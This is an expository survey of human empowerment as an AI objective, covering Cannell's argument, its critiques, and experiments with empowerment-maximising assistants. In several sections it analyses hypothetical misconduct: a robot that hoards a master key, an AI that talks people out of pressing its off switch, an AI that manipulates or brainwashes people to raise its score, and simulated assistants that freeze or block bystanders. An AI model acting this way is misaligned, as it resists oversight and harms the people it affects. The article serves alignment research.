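| Transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (protect itself) |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's path but couldn't harm the robot. When the person was close enough to the beam to get past it, human empowerment was highest with the robot standing in the beam. It was low when the robot stood right beside the person, where it got in the way.

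Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment because the other two measures give a robot no reason to stay near people. In another simulation, the robot shut down whenever the person came within a certain distance. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher in a ring at about that distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping forward, so a robot that maximises it has a reason to stay where someone can switch it off. The robot's own empowerment began to fall there, because both measures depended on control of the robot's position, which the robot and the person could not both have. Maximising its own empowerment would therefore give the robot a reason to keep away.

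A robot can also raise transfer empowerment by responding consistently to what a person does, which lets people learn to direct it with gestures. The measure doesn't depend on what the responses are, so a robot that always went left when someone pointed right would score as well as an obedient one.

It is unclear how to combine the three measures. With a strict ranking like Asimov's, the robot would in practice consider only human empowerment, because some action can nearly always raise that a little. A weighted sum avoids this problem. In a dungeon game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, a computer-controlled companion that used a weighted sum first escaped its own death and then rescued the player, who had health to spare. But the weights can determine who ends up with the power, as they did for the robot that followed the maximum occupancy principle.

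Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would suffice if the robot looked far enough ahead, because a robot that stays in working order and responds to people will be useful to them later. They imagine a robot that can prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth only by scratching one person. Asimov's laws, read strictly, forbid the scratch, but losing all the robots would leave people with much less help and protection. They don't test this conjecture, but if it is right, the robot would have a reason to preserve itself for people's sake.

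They treat the method as secondary to the robot's main task and don't offer it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also think it works best for short-term interactions. Environmental laws, for example, restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later, and a robot with a short horizon would count only the restriction.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell (2022) goes much further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a LessWrong post. It proposes human empowerment as nearly the whole objective of an AI far more capable than people. The argument has four main steps:

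1. Power is useful for nearly all long-term goals, so a capable AI will need some way to estimate it.
2. Such an AI will also have a model of the world that includes itself and other people.
3. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, find itself in each one and aim for those where it has the most power. An altruistic AI could do the same calculation for people instead.
4. People with more power can better pursue whatever they value, so the AI doesn't need to learn what that is.

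The last step is attractive because human values are complicated and change over time, so an AI that relied on a detailed model of them would make larger errors the further ahead it planned. Cannell also argues that most technical obstacles to estimating people's empowerment would hinder a selfish AI just as much, so anyone who builds a very capable AI will have to overcome them.

In the comments, Cannell states the central claim more formally. Let $P(w_t)$ be a person's power in the state of the world at time $t$, let $V(w_t)$ be how much the person values that state, and let $f$ pick the plan that maximises a sum. Then, for a wide range of values,

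$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

The more a person cares about the distant future, the closer the best plan for gaining power comes to the best plan for getting what they value.

The theorems on power-seeking show that, in certain environments, most goals favour keeping more options open, but not that collecting options forever achieves those goals. Suppose a person with a key to all eight rooms, whose only goal is to be in room 5, gets one point for each step spent there. The best plan is to go to room 5 and stay. A plan that only maximises the number of reachable rooms gives the person no reason to go there, so it may never earn a point. Raising $\gamma$ makes the loss larger.

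In Cannell's more defensible version, maximising people's power now helps them get what they value later. But they eventually have to stop accumulating power and start using it, and much of the dispute is about whether the AI would let them.

### Faults in the formula

Some of the objections, including two that Cannell raises, apply only to the way empowerment is usually calculated. If the formula measures a person's influence on what they observe, a mirror or a computer that repeats whatever they type gives them a great deal of empowerment. Measuring their influence on the state of the world instead largely solves this.

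The other problem is that the formula counts actions that nobody could work out how to take, as in the earlier example of the winning lottery ticket. It treats billions of dollars in cryptocurrency as about as accessible as money in the bank, because anyone with an internet connection could take control of them by typing the right sequence of characters. Cannell suggests that the AI would need a realistic model of what a person can compute.

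A commenter on the post went further, arguing that an AI could maximise the formula by forcing a person to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every choice would lead to a different future, but the person would not know which. The same problem arises in a lift with scrambled button labels. A passenger has 3 bits of empowerment over eight rooms, but someone who wants room 5 has only a one-in-eight chance of pressing the right button first time.

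Heitzig and Potham object more generally that channel capacity doesn't measure whether people can attain their goals and doesn't allow for the limits of human reasoning. Their alternative, which a later section covers, starts from the probability that a person reaches each possible goal. The faults in the channel-capacity formula could be disastrous if a powerful AI maximised it as it stands. But they can probably be repaired, and none shows that it is wrong to aim at giving people more power.

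### Power that nobody may spend

The next objection would apply even to a perfect formula. Charlie Steiner pointed out in the comments that an AI whose only goal is for someone to be powerful will oppose whatever they want to do with their power, because doing it might use the power up. Byrnes (2022) develops the point in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, arguing that people want power partly as a means to things like friendship, beauty and fun. An AI whose goal is always for them to be powerful later has a reason to stop them from spending power now, however long they wait.

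Zhao, another commenter, gives two examples of people who choose to have fewer options for a while: tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Zhao also cites an experiment, described in the next section, in which a copilot that gave too much weight to empowerment kept a simulated lunar lander hovering when the pilot needed to land. Similarly, if the person in the eight-room example decided to give their new key to a friend and go back to four rooms, their score would fall from 3 bits to 2, so the robot would have an incentive to stop them.

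Cannell replies that people who seem to give up power are often exchanging one kind for another. The submarine trip costs money but brings knowledge and a story to share with friends. Cannell also argues that the lander game ends too soon to be a fair test, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of work ahead would keep more options open by landing safely. The point about the lander is convincing, but the one about the tourists is less so, since they might want to see the ocean floor even if they could never tell anyone about it.

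The hardest case in the discussion is a person who wants to die. Cannell accepts that the AI would prevent suicide and thinks it should, because most suicidal people would rather end their suffering without dying if they could. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the right choice. A dead person has no empowerment, so an AI with this objective would oppose a terminally ill person's carefully considered decision to die just as it would oppose a suicide attempt made in temporary despair.

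Cannell's best answer, in a reply included in Byrnes's post, is that designers could have the AI maximise people's empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048. The AI would then have no reason to influence how people spent their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this removes the specific problem. Until 2048, though, the objective would still favour people saving their power over spending it, and it would give the AI no reason to protect anything that mattered only after that year.

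Cannell would therefore replace the single date with a schedule that reflects how people weigh the present against the future. The AI would have to learn this schedule from people, so it would still need to know something about their values.

### What people want besides power

Byrnes also argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, even if evolution produced these desires because they helped our ancestors gain power. Cannell replies that much of what people find fun involves gaining power, as in many popular video games, and that the rest is mostly short-term pleasure, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. The word "almost" in the title allows for such short-term desires, which Cannell thinks an AI could learn more easily than long-term ones.

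Byrnes argues that an AI that cared enough about human flourishing would empower people as a means to that, so a separate goal of empowering them would be unnecessary or even harmful. Giving people more power may also sometimes take away things they value. For example, if a system of automated contracts coordinated people better than trust and friendship do, an AI whose only goal was to empower people might set up the system and remove their capacity for those feelings. Cannell expects that learned short-term values and limits on how far the AI may change people would prevent this.

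Cannell nevertheless accepts some surprising consequences, finding it plausible that the AI would favor mind uploading and a smaller biological population. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the objective.

A better formula wouldn't solve this problem, because any accurate measure of power over the building would give the same score to someone in constant pain and someone who feels well, as long as both can enter all eight rooms. This is a strong objection to making empowerment nearly the whole goal, but a much weaker one to using empowerment to stop an AI from locking people in, since nearly everyone would object to being locked in, whatever their idea of a good life.

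### An AI that needs power of its own

Cannell says an altruistic AI would first seek power for itself, because early on it would probably help people most by improving its own abilities. At first, its plans would look much like a selfish AI's, so people would find it very hard to tell the two apart by the AIs' words or actions. Cannell suggests studying the AI's internal workings and testing it in closed simulations, where the difference might show sooner.

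This is a serious weakness in an objective meant to restrain power-seeking. Suppose the eight-room robot has a fifth action, taking the master key and opening any door the person asks it to. The person can then reach all eight rooms and scores 3 bits, the same as with their own key. If the robot could also use the master key to fetch tools that would help the person later, it would prefer to keep the key. The person's power would then depend on the robot's continued cooperation, which the objective counts as a disadvantage only if the robot expects that it might stop cooperating.

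Cannell argues that an AI that truly wants to empower someone would also want to give them power over itself. This is partly right. Suppose the robot opens every door on request, so the person can reach all eight rooms with its help but only rooms 1 to 4 without it, and the robot's off switch is in room 1. If the person can tell whether the robot is on, a working switch gives them 12 possible situations, eight with the robot on and four with it off. That is about 3.6 bits, compared with 3 if the robot disables the switch, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. But if the person turns the robot off and can't turn it back on, they are left with 2 bits. The robot's objective therefore favors the person having the switch but never pressing it, and the robot might try to talk them out of pressing it.

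Cannell thinks corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. But if people can't tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one, they can't know whether it started with the wrong objective.

### Whose power, and how far ahead

To calculate a person's empowerment, a robot has to recognise the person and know what they can do and sense. Salge and Polani discuss the case of one person, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) notes, and they acknowledge that even this case is difficult.

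Cannell wants the AI to empower humanity broadly, and perhaps animals and other agents too, but is unsure how to add up the power of many people. Cannell warns that an AI serving only a few specified people might try to end human reproduction, since children use resources that could go to those people. In the eight-room building, a robot that counted only one resident would take a key from a second resident and give it to the first. The next section covers Yang and colleagues' study of this kind of harm.

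Byrnes raised a related difficulty in the comments by asking how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. People have no clear answer, because they understand empowerment mainly from everyday examples of people helping each other. An AI that learned the idea from the same examples might apply it strangely in a very different future. Byrnes would rather have researchers work out a formula now and teach it to the AI directly.

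Zhao points out that an AI with too short a time horizon would be short-sighted, while one with too long a horizon would never let people spend their money. Any fixed cutoff would also create difficult cases near the deadline. Designers of any objective about people's power will have to decide how far ahead to measure that power and whose power to count. These open questions don't refute the idea, but bad answers could do as much damage as a bad formula.

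### Changing people to raise the score

An AI might also raise people's power by changing the people themselves. In the comments on Cannell's post, Byrnes imagines an AI that could either gather resources on Monday and give them to someone on Tuesday, or spend Monday brainwashing that person to be more power-hungry, so that they gathered more resources themselves from Tuesday on. Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would favour the first option.

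Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people could produce the wealth itself, and that it can't empower a particular person without preserving that person's identity. But Cannell also expects that people's minds would eventually limit their power, and that the AI would then try to alter their minds, probably in their long-term interest. Steiner argues that the AI would steer everyone towards wanting power, whatever they valued at the start, and would change everything that its definition of identity didn't protect. Cannell partly agrees, saying that without such protection the AI would want people to keep sacrificing the present for the long term.

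The formula itself doesn't reward changing what someone wants at a given moment, because it depends on everything they could do, regardless of what they would choose. The incentive to change what people want comes from counting their power over time, since a person who enjoys spending will have fewer options next year. A handover date would weaken this incentive, but the AI could still gain by making people thriftier before then.

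In a later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the problem lies in the underlying concepts, not just in the formulas. People ordinarily think of empowerment as being able to get what they freely want, and of manipulation as someone else's will driving their actions. But every desire has causes, and even true information can change what a person wants. The better an AI can predict someone, the harder it is to draw a principled line between advising and manipulating them.

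Byrnes also doubts that an AI could learn the difference from its own case. An AI that wants paperclips only has to protect a fixed goal, whereas people are still working out what they want. The same difficulty affects other proposals, including corrigibility and AUP, so it gives designers little reason to prefer those to human empowerment. But it does mean a robot could gain control of someone without locking a door. If it persuaded the person in the eight-room building never to leave room 1, they would still have their key and score 3 bits.

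## Experiments with assistants that increase a person's empowerment

Several research groups have built small assistants with human empowerment as a goal. Most of these groups were trying to solve a practical problem, not to make superintelligence safe. An assistant usually has to guess what a person is trying to do, and if it guesses wrong, its help can be worse than no help. An assistant that gives the person more control might not have to guess.

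### Blocks, a lunar lander and a crowd

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}},$$

where the first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, the second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c$ is a weight.

Their first test trapped a simulated person in a grid behind blocks that only the assistant could move. They compared the empowerment assistant with assistants that inferred the person's goal from their movements. When four blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, the empowerment assistant helped them reach their goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, also always succeeded and averaged only 2.57 steps. But the success rate of goal inference fell to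 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further information.

In the second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could override the player's controls. Each person played 50 games with a copilot trained with an empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the first copilot and 17% with the second. They also agreed more strongly that the first copilot made parts of the task easier, but their sense of control wasn't significantly higher with it once the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions. Some comments suggested that players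 had gained stability but lost some control over the left and right thrusters.

True empowerment took too long to calculate during a game, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely their end points varied. This measure doesn't separate the player's influence from the copilot's, because both steer the same craft. It rewards keeping many places within the craft's reach, whoever is steering.

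The researchers tried values of the empowerment term's weight, $c$, from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and found that 0.001 worked best. When $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A lander in mid-air can still reach many places and one on the ground can't, so this is a small, real case of an assistant preventing someone from using up their options. The game's ordinary reward for landing kept the problem in check as long as $c$ was small.

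Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly combined empowerment with a task. Their robot had to cross a space shared with five simulated pedestrians, and its reward included the empowerment of the pedestrians around it. The pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, compared with 10.7 seconds with the best competing robot. They also took 9.1 seconds when they couldn't see the robot, so on this measure it hardly disturbed them. The robot took 10.9 seconds to reach its destination, only 0.3 seconds longer than the competing robot. Thirty people who each steered a pedestrian in a simulator gave the empowerment robot the highest ratings for social behaviour.

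### Counting another agent's choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) drew on the theorems on power-seeking, usually a reason for worry, to design a helper for someone whose goals it doesn't know. If being able to reach many states is useful for most goals, the helper can support that person by increasing the number of states they can reach. They proposed three measures of an agent's choice: the number of states it can reach within $n$ steps, the entropy of its state after $n$ steps, and the entropy of its next action.

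In one small grid, a "leader" could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. For comparison, the researchers ran Du and colleagues' method, with which the helper opened the door when it looked 3 steps ahead, but not 1 or 12.

In another grid, the leader's only goal was an apple at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader could reach it without help, but a helper with a short horizon sometimes blocked the entrance to give the leader more choices, because an agent in a dead end has few. Longer horizons solved the problem.

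In their two larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only the simplest measure, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, the leader could collect an apple only if the helper stood on the other side of it. The helper did about as well as one rewarded directly for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. The researchers suggest this was because the entropy measure gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the shared reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader.

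A more capable helper could raise this score without helping, by making the person's decision harder. Someone who knows exactly what to do next has almost no entropy in their next action, so making them less sure increases it. None of the tests gave the helper an easy way to do this.

### Measuring the influence people actually use

The next advance was a measure that worked in larger environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the definition of empowerment with the influence that a person's behaviour actually has. They call this effective empowerment:

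$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$ and $s^+$ is a state at some randomly chosen later time. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the original version potential empowerment.

Potential and effective empowerment can differ widely. A person with a key to all eight rooms has a potential empowerment of 3 bits whatever they do, but an effective empowerment of zero if they always go to the same room. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore has a reason to help people with the options they use, which is often sensible. But it could also increase effective empowerment by getting people to vary their habits.

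The assistant estimates this measure much as EELMA does for language model agents, and uses the estimate as its reward. The researchers tested the method without real people, in block grids and in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. The grids were like those of Du and colleagues, but with up to ten blocks instead of two. The new method clearly outperformed the old one there, and the old one did worse than moving blocks at random. In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91.3 with the new assistant, 69.3 with one that acted at random, 39.2 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 5.1 with the older empowerment method.

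Myers and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough horizon, greater effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of a person's average reward across possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, which real goals aren't. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that an assistant that maximises empowerment may reject an interface that lets someone achieve every goal in favour of one that gives them broad influence over things irrelevant to all their goals. For example, a light dimmer with 1,000 distinguishable settings gives a person about 10 bits of empowerment, while a key to eight rooms gives 3, even if the person only needs to get into the rooms.

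The researchers raise two safety concerns. An assistant shouldn't discourage a couple from having a child because they could then travel to fewer places on holiday. Someone could also trivially reverse the sign of the reward, so that the same method minimised a political opponent's empowerment.

### A coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code that contains one wrong assumption, and the programmer accepts the code and then spends time fixing it. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

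Their method, called Empower, prepares training examples from finished programs:

1. It cuts a program at a random point and keeps the text before the cut.
2. It asks a language model how likely each possible length of the remaining text is, given what came before.
3. It selects the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, $2^{-\eta}$.
4. It trains the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

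Suppose the threshold parameter $\eta$ is 0.32, which makes the threshold about 0.80. The next four tokens finish a routine line, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. Their product is 0.89, which is above the threshold, so the suggestion includes all four. The fifth token determines which of two algorithms the code uses, and it has a probability of 0.6. Including it would reduce the product to 0.54, so the suggestion ends before it.

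The link to empowerment is an inequality. If $\ell$ is the programmer's next token and $\ell^+$ is the later text, then

$$I(\ell;\ell^+ \mid \text{text so far}) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid \text{text so far}).$$

A token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there was uncertainty about the token itself. When the next token is almost certain, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over what follows, so the assistant might as well type it and let the programmer reach the next real choice sooner.

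The inequality works in only one direction. A variable's name may be hard to predict yet make no difference to the program. A predictable line can also matter a great deal. For example, if most programmers use an insecure setting, the assistant will fill it in. Low empowerment in this sense means only that the programmer would probably have written the line anyway, so the line may still be harmful.

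Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. A larger language model had written the solutions, although the method is meant for text by people. They tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with another model simulating the programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems that each pair of assistant and programmer solved. The last column gives the best result among the other assistants, which included the untrained model and versions trained on suggestions of fixed or random length.

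| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, though its lead in the fifth was within the margin of error. A high acceptance rate didn't guarantee success. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and only 32% from Empower, but solved far more problems with Empower. Empower also did best on a score that gave less credit for a correct program the more text the programmer had to read and write. The experiments didn't include a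 simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how any of the assistants compares with having none.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One assistant used Empower with $\eta = 4$, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens. The researchers had chosen both after a pilot study. Each person worked on a single problem, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it with no assistant, then 15 minutes with each assistant in random order.

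| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

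All the differences the researchers tested were statistically significant except the one in relevance. Based on the averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so people preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. This fits the idea that Empower left them more control, but shorter suggestions are also quicker to read and less annoying when wrong. Comparing Empower with an untrained model that made the same number of suggestions, of the same length, would have been more revealing. With $\eta = 4$, the probability threshold is only about 0.06, so Empower could suggest text that was far from certain.

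Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they wrote more working programs or kept more control over them. Preferences are a weak guide to control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, finds that this use has meaningful potential to disempower them, and warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine their empowerment in the long run.

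Empower's assistant never plans how to raise anyone's empowerment score, which is the method's most important feature for safety. The probability threshold only determines which examples the assistant learns to imitate, so the assistant has no reason to give the programmer useless choices or to gather resources on their behalf. But for the same reason, the study can't show what happens when an agent pursues human empowerment as a goal.

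The researchers hope to extend the method to agents that act for people. Such an agent would take an action whenever the person would predictably take it. This is riskier than completing a line of code, because a person may predictably click "agree" or delete a folder at the end of a project, and either action can be hard to undo.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A programmer usually works on a file alone, but a robot in a building affects everyone there. Yang and colleagues study what happens to a bystander, someone who shares the assistant's surroundings but whom it isn't trying to help. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the only meeting rooms. It can harm the rest of the team without intending to, because it may treat their lost flexibility as part of the office environment.

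They measure effective empowerment over a fixed number of steps and add it up, with discounting, over everything that happens in an episode. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's total when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, then the bystander disempowerment caused by a trained policy $\pi_A$ is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same environment. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the result is positive.

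Showing this in the eight-room example requires adding a second person. Suppose both people can reach rooms 1 to 4, and the robot can give the first person an extra key. The extra key works only after the robot resets the locks, and the second person's old key then opens only room 1.

| The robot's action | First person (the user) | Second person (the bystander) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 4 rooms (2 bits) | 4 rooms (2 bits) |
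| Give the first person the extra key | 8 rooms (3 bits) | 1 room (0 bits) |

A robot that maximises the user's empowerment gives the user the key, which raises the user's empowerment by 1 bit but lowers the bystander's by 2 bits. The same objective looked beneficial when the user was the only person in the building. A side-effect penalty on the robot's own options wouldn't protect the bystander, because it doesn't measure how many rooms the bystander can enter.

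Yang and colleagues call an action a local trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. They prove that the bystander ends up worse off if the trained assistant takes these actions often enough for the total loss to exceed anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour. Suppose each trade-off lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, and the trained assistant takes six more of them than the reference assistant, after discounting. If the rest of its behaviour raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall.

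The theorem's proof does little more than add up the bystander's losses, and it doesn't use the user's gains. The gains matter because they explain why an assistant trained to help the user would choose these actions. The theorem also shows that a building with one scarce key isn't enough to cause harm. The outcome depends on how often the assistant uses the opportunity, which designers can't determine from the floor plan.

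### How often it happened

To measure this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds on 5-by-5 grids. Each contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander take the shortest route to their own goals, and each gets a new goal after reaching one. Boxes can block their way, and only the assistant can move the boxes.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. In every layout they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, without information about goals, and another to help the user reach their inferred goal. Neither got a reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

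| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large difference in the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do. More ability didn't always mean more harm, since the rate among the empowerment assistants fell significantly when they could move any box. The researchers suspect that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often.

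The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. The researchers looked for these in the layouts with the greatest disempowerment, so they may not be typical:

- An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it.
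- When a bystander started out trapped in a corner, an assistant that could move any box left the trap in place, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

The assistant in the last row of the table rarely needs to freeze anyone, which Yang and colleagues trace to how they estimated the user's empowerment. They assumed that the bystander would move at random whatever the assistant did, so freezing the bystander had no expected benefit. A more accurate model might make the bystander less safe, because the assistant could then favour freezing them to make the user's actions more reliable. The low rate of freezing is therefore weak evidence that empowerment is a much safer objective than helping with a goal.

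The results also depend on the baseline. Yang and colleagues used an assistant that acts at random, not one that does nothing. A random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the trap alone counts as disempowering the bystander, which it wouldn't with a do-nothing baseline. A random baseline can also understate a loss. In the eight-room example, a robot that chose at random between the two actions would leave the bystander with 1 bit on average. If the robot always hands over the key, the bystander loses 2 bits, but the loss is only 1 bit when measured against the random robot. A random assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander, so the rates in the last row may be lower than they would be against an assistant that never did.

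The measurement also differs from the definition. The definition makes the bystander's empowerment depend on how the trained assistant will respond to them. The published procedure instead has everyone, including the assistant, act at random for three steps and records where the bystander ends up. It can detect that the assistant has led the bystander into a confined position, but not that the assistant would block them if they tried to leave.

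These problems make the exact percentages hard to interpret, and the percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much. But these limitations don't undermine the main finding that an assistant with no goal of harming anyone or gaining power for itself can learn to stand on someone else's destination because its objective doesn't include that person.

### Counting the bystander as well

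One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the eight-room example, the sum is 4 bits if the robot does nothing and 3 bits if it gives the first person the key, so it does nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 more layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

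This drop in the user's success isn't necessarily a fault, since the earlier success came partly at the bystander's expense. But it would give a company selling personal assistants a commercial reason not to use the joint objective. The researchers also note that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowded place.

The weights are another problem. If the robot gives the bystander's bits less than half the weight of the user's, it still hands over the key. Equal weights don't always protect the bystander either. Suppose the key let three people instead of one into all eight rooms. Together they would gain 3 bits, which outweighs the bystander's loss of 2, so the robot would shut the bystander in. The next section covers Heitzig and Potham's proposal for combining people's power in a way that gives priority to those who have least.

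### Assistants with nothing to gain

None of these experiments gave an assistant a way to gain power for itself. The assistants could move boxes, fire thrusters or suggest text, and those abilities stayed the same throughout. They couldn't earn money, copy themselves or acquire an administrator's password to help more effectively later. Cannell expected an altruistic AI to begin by gathering power of its own. These studies don't test whether it would, or whether it would hand that power over afterwards.

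The results on ability need the same caution. In Disempower-Grid, a more capable assistant has more permitted moves on a grid of 25 squares, in episodes of 50 steps, but it isn't better at long-term planning or at persuading people. The fall from 56% to 31% is therefore little reason to expect highly capable agents to do less harm to bystanders.

Only 68 people took part in the three studies with human participants. They used an assistant in a game, a simulator or a short programming exercise. None of them relied on it for anything important or had time to become dependent on it.

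Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would produce a general power-seeking agent, but say their own work doesn't pose this risk because it focuses on collaboration with people. This argument is reasonable for an assistant that learns where to stop typing, but less clearly so for an agent like the one Cannell describes, which would make long-term plans to raise people's empowerment.

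Researchers could test this directly, without building anything dangerous, by placing a language model agent in a simulated company. The agent could either grant an employee new permissions or keep those permissions and act on the employee's requests. Both choices could give the employee the same empowerment score, as happens when the eight-room robot offers to open every door on request. Song and colleagues' method could track how much influence the agent gained. The researchers could then have the employee ask for the permissions back.

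## An objective based on people's ability to reach their goals

Assistants that maximise someone's empowerment have had two recurring problems. The formula gives credit for influence that the person can't use or doesn't want, and an assistant that counts one person's options can take away another's. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective to deal with both problems and described it in 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In August 2026 they derived most of its formulas from explicit axioms. The objective depends on how likely each person would be to reach each of many possible goals, and it gives priority to the people with the least power.

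The robot needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, including their mistakes, their habits and what they expect of one another. It never tries to work out which goal a person actually has.

### From goals to power

A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which they are in room 5. If $C_h^g(s)$ is the capability of person $h$ to attain goal $g$ from state $s$, then

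$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. (The value is 0 if everything ends before the person attains the goal.) Someone who is certain to reach room 5 in three steps has a capability of 0.97 for that goal if $\gamma_h = 0.99$. The average over next states takes into account how the person would act while pursuing $g$, and also what the robot would do. If the robot would open a door on request, the room behind it counts as attainable.

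Six axioms narrow the choice of formula. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and it must rise when the prospects at the next step improve. The axioms still allow other formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

A person's goal-attainment power combines these capabilities over all possible goals:

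$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

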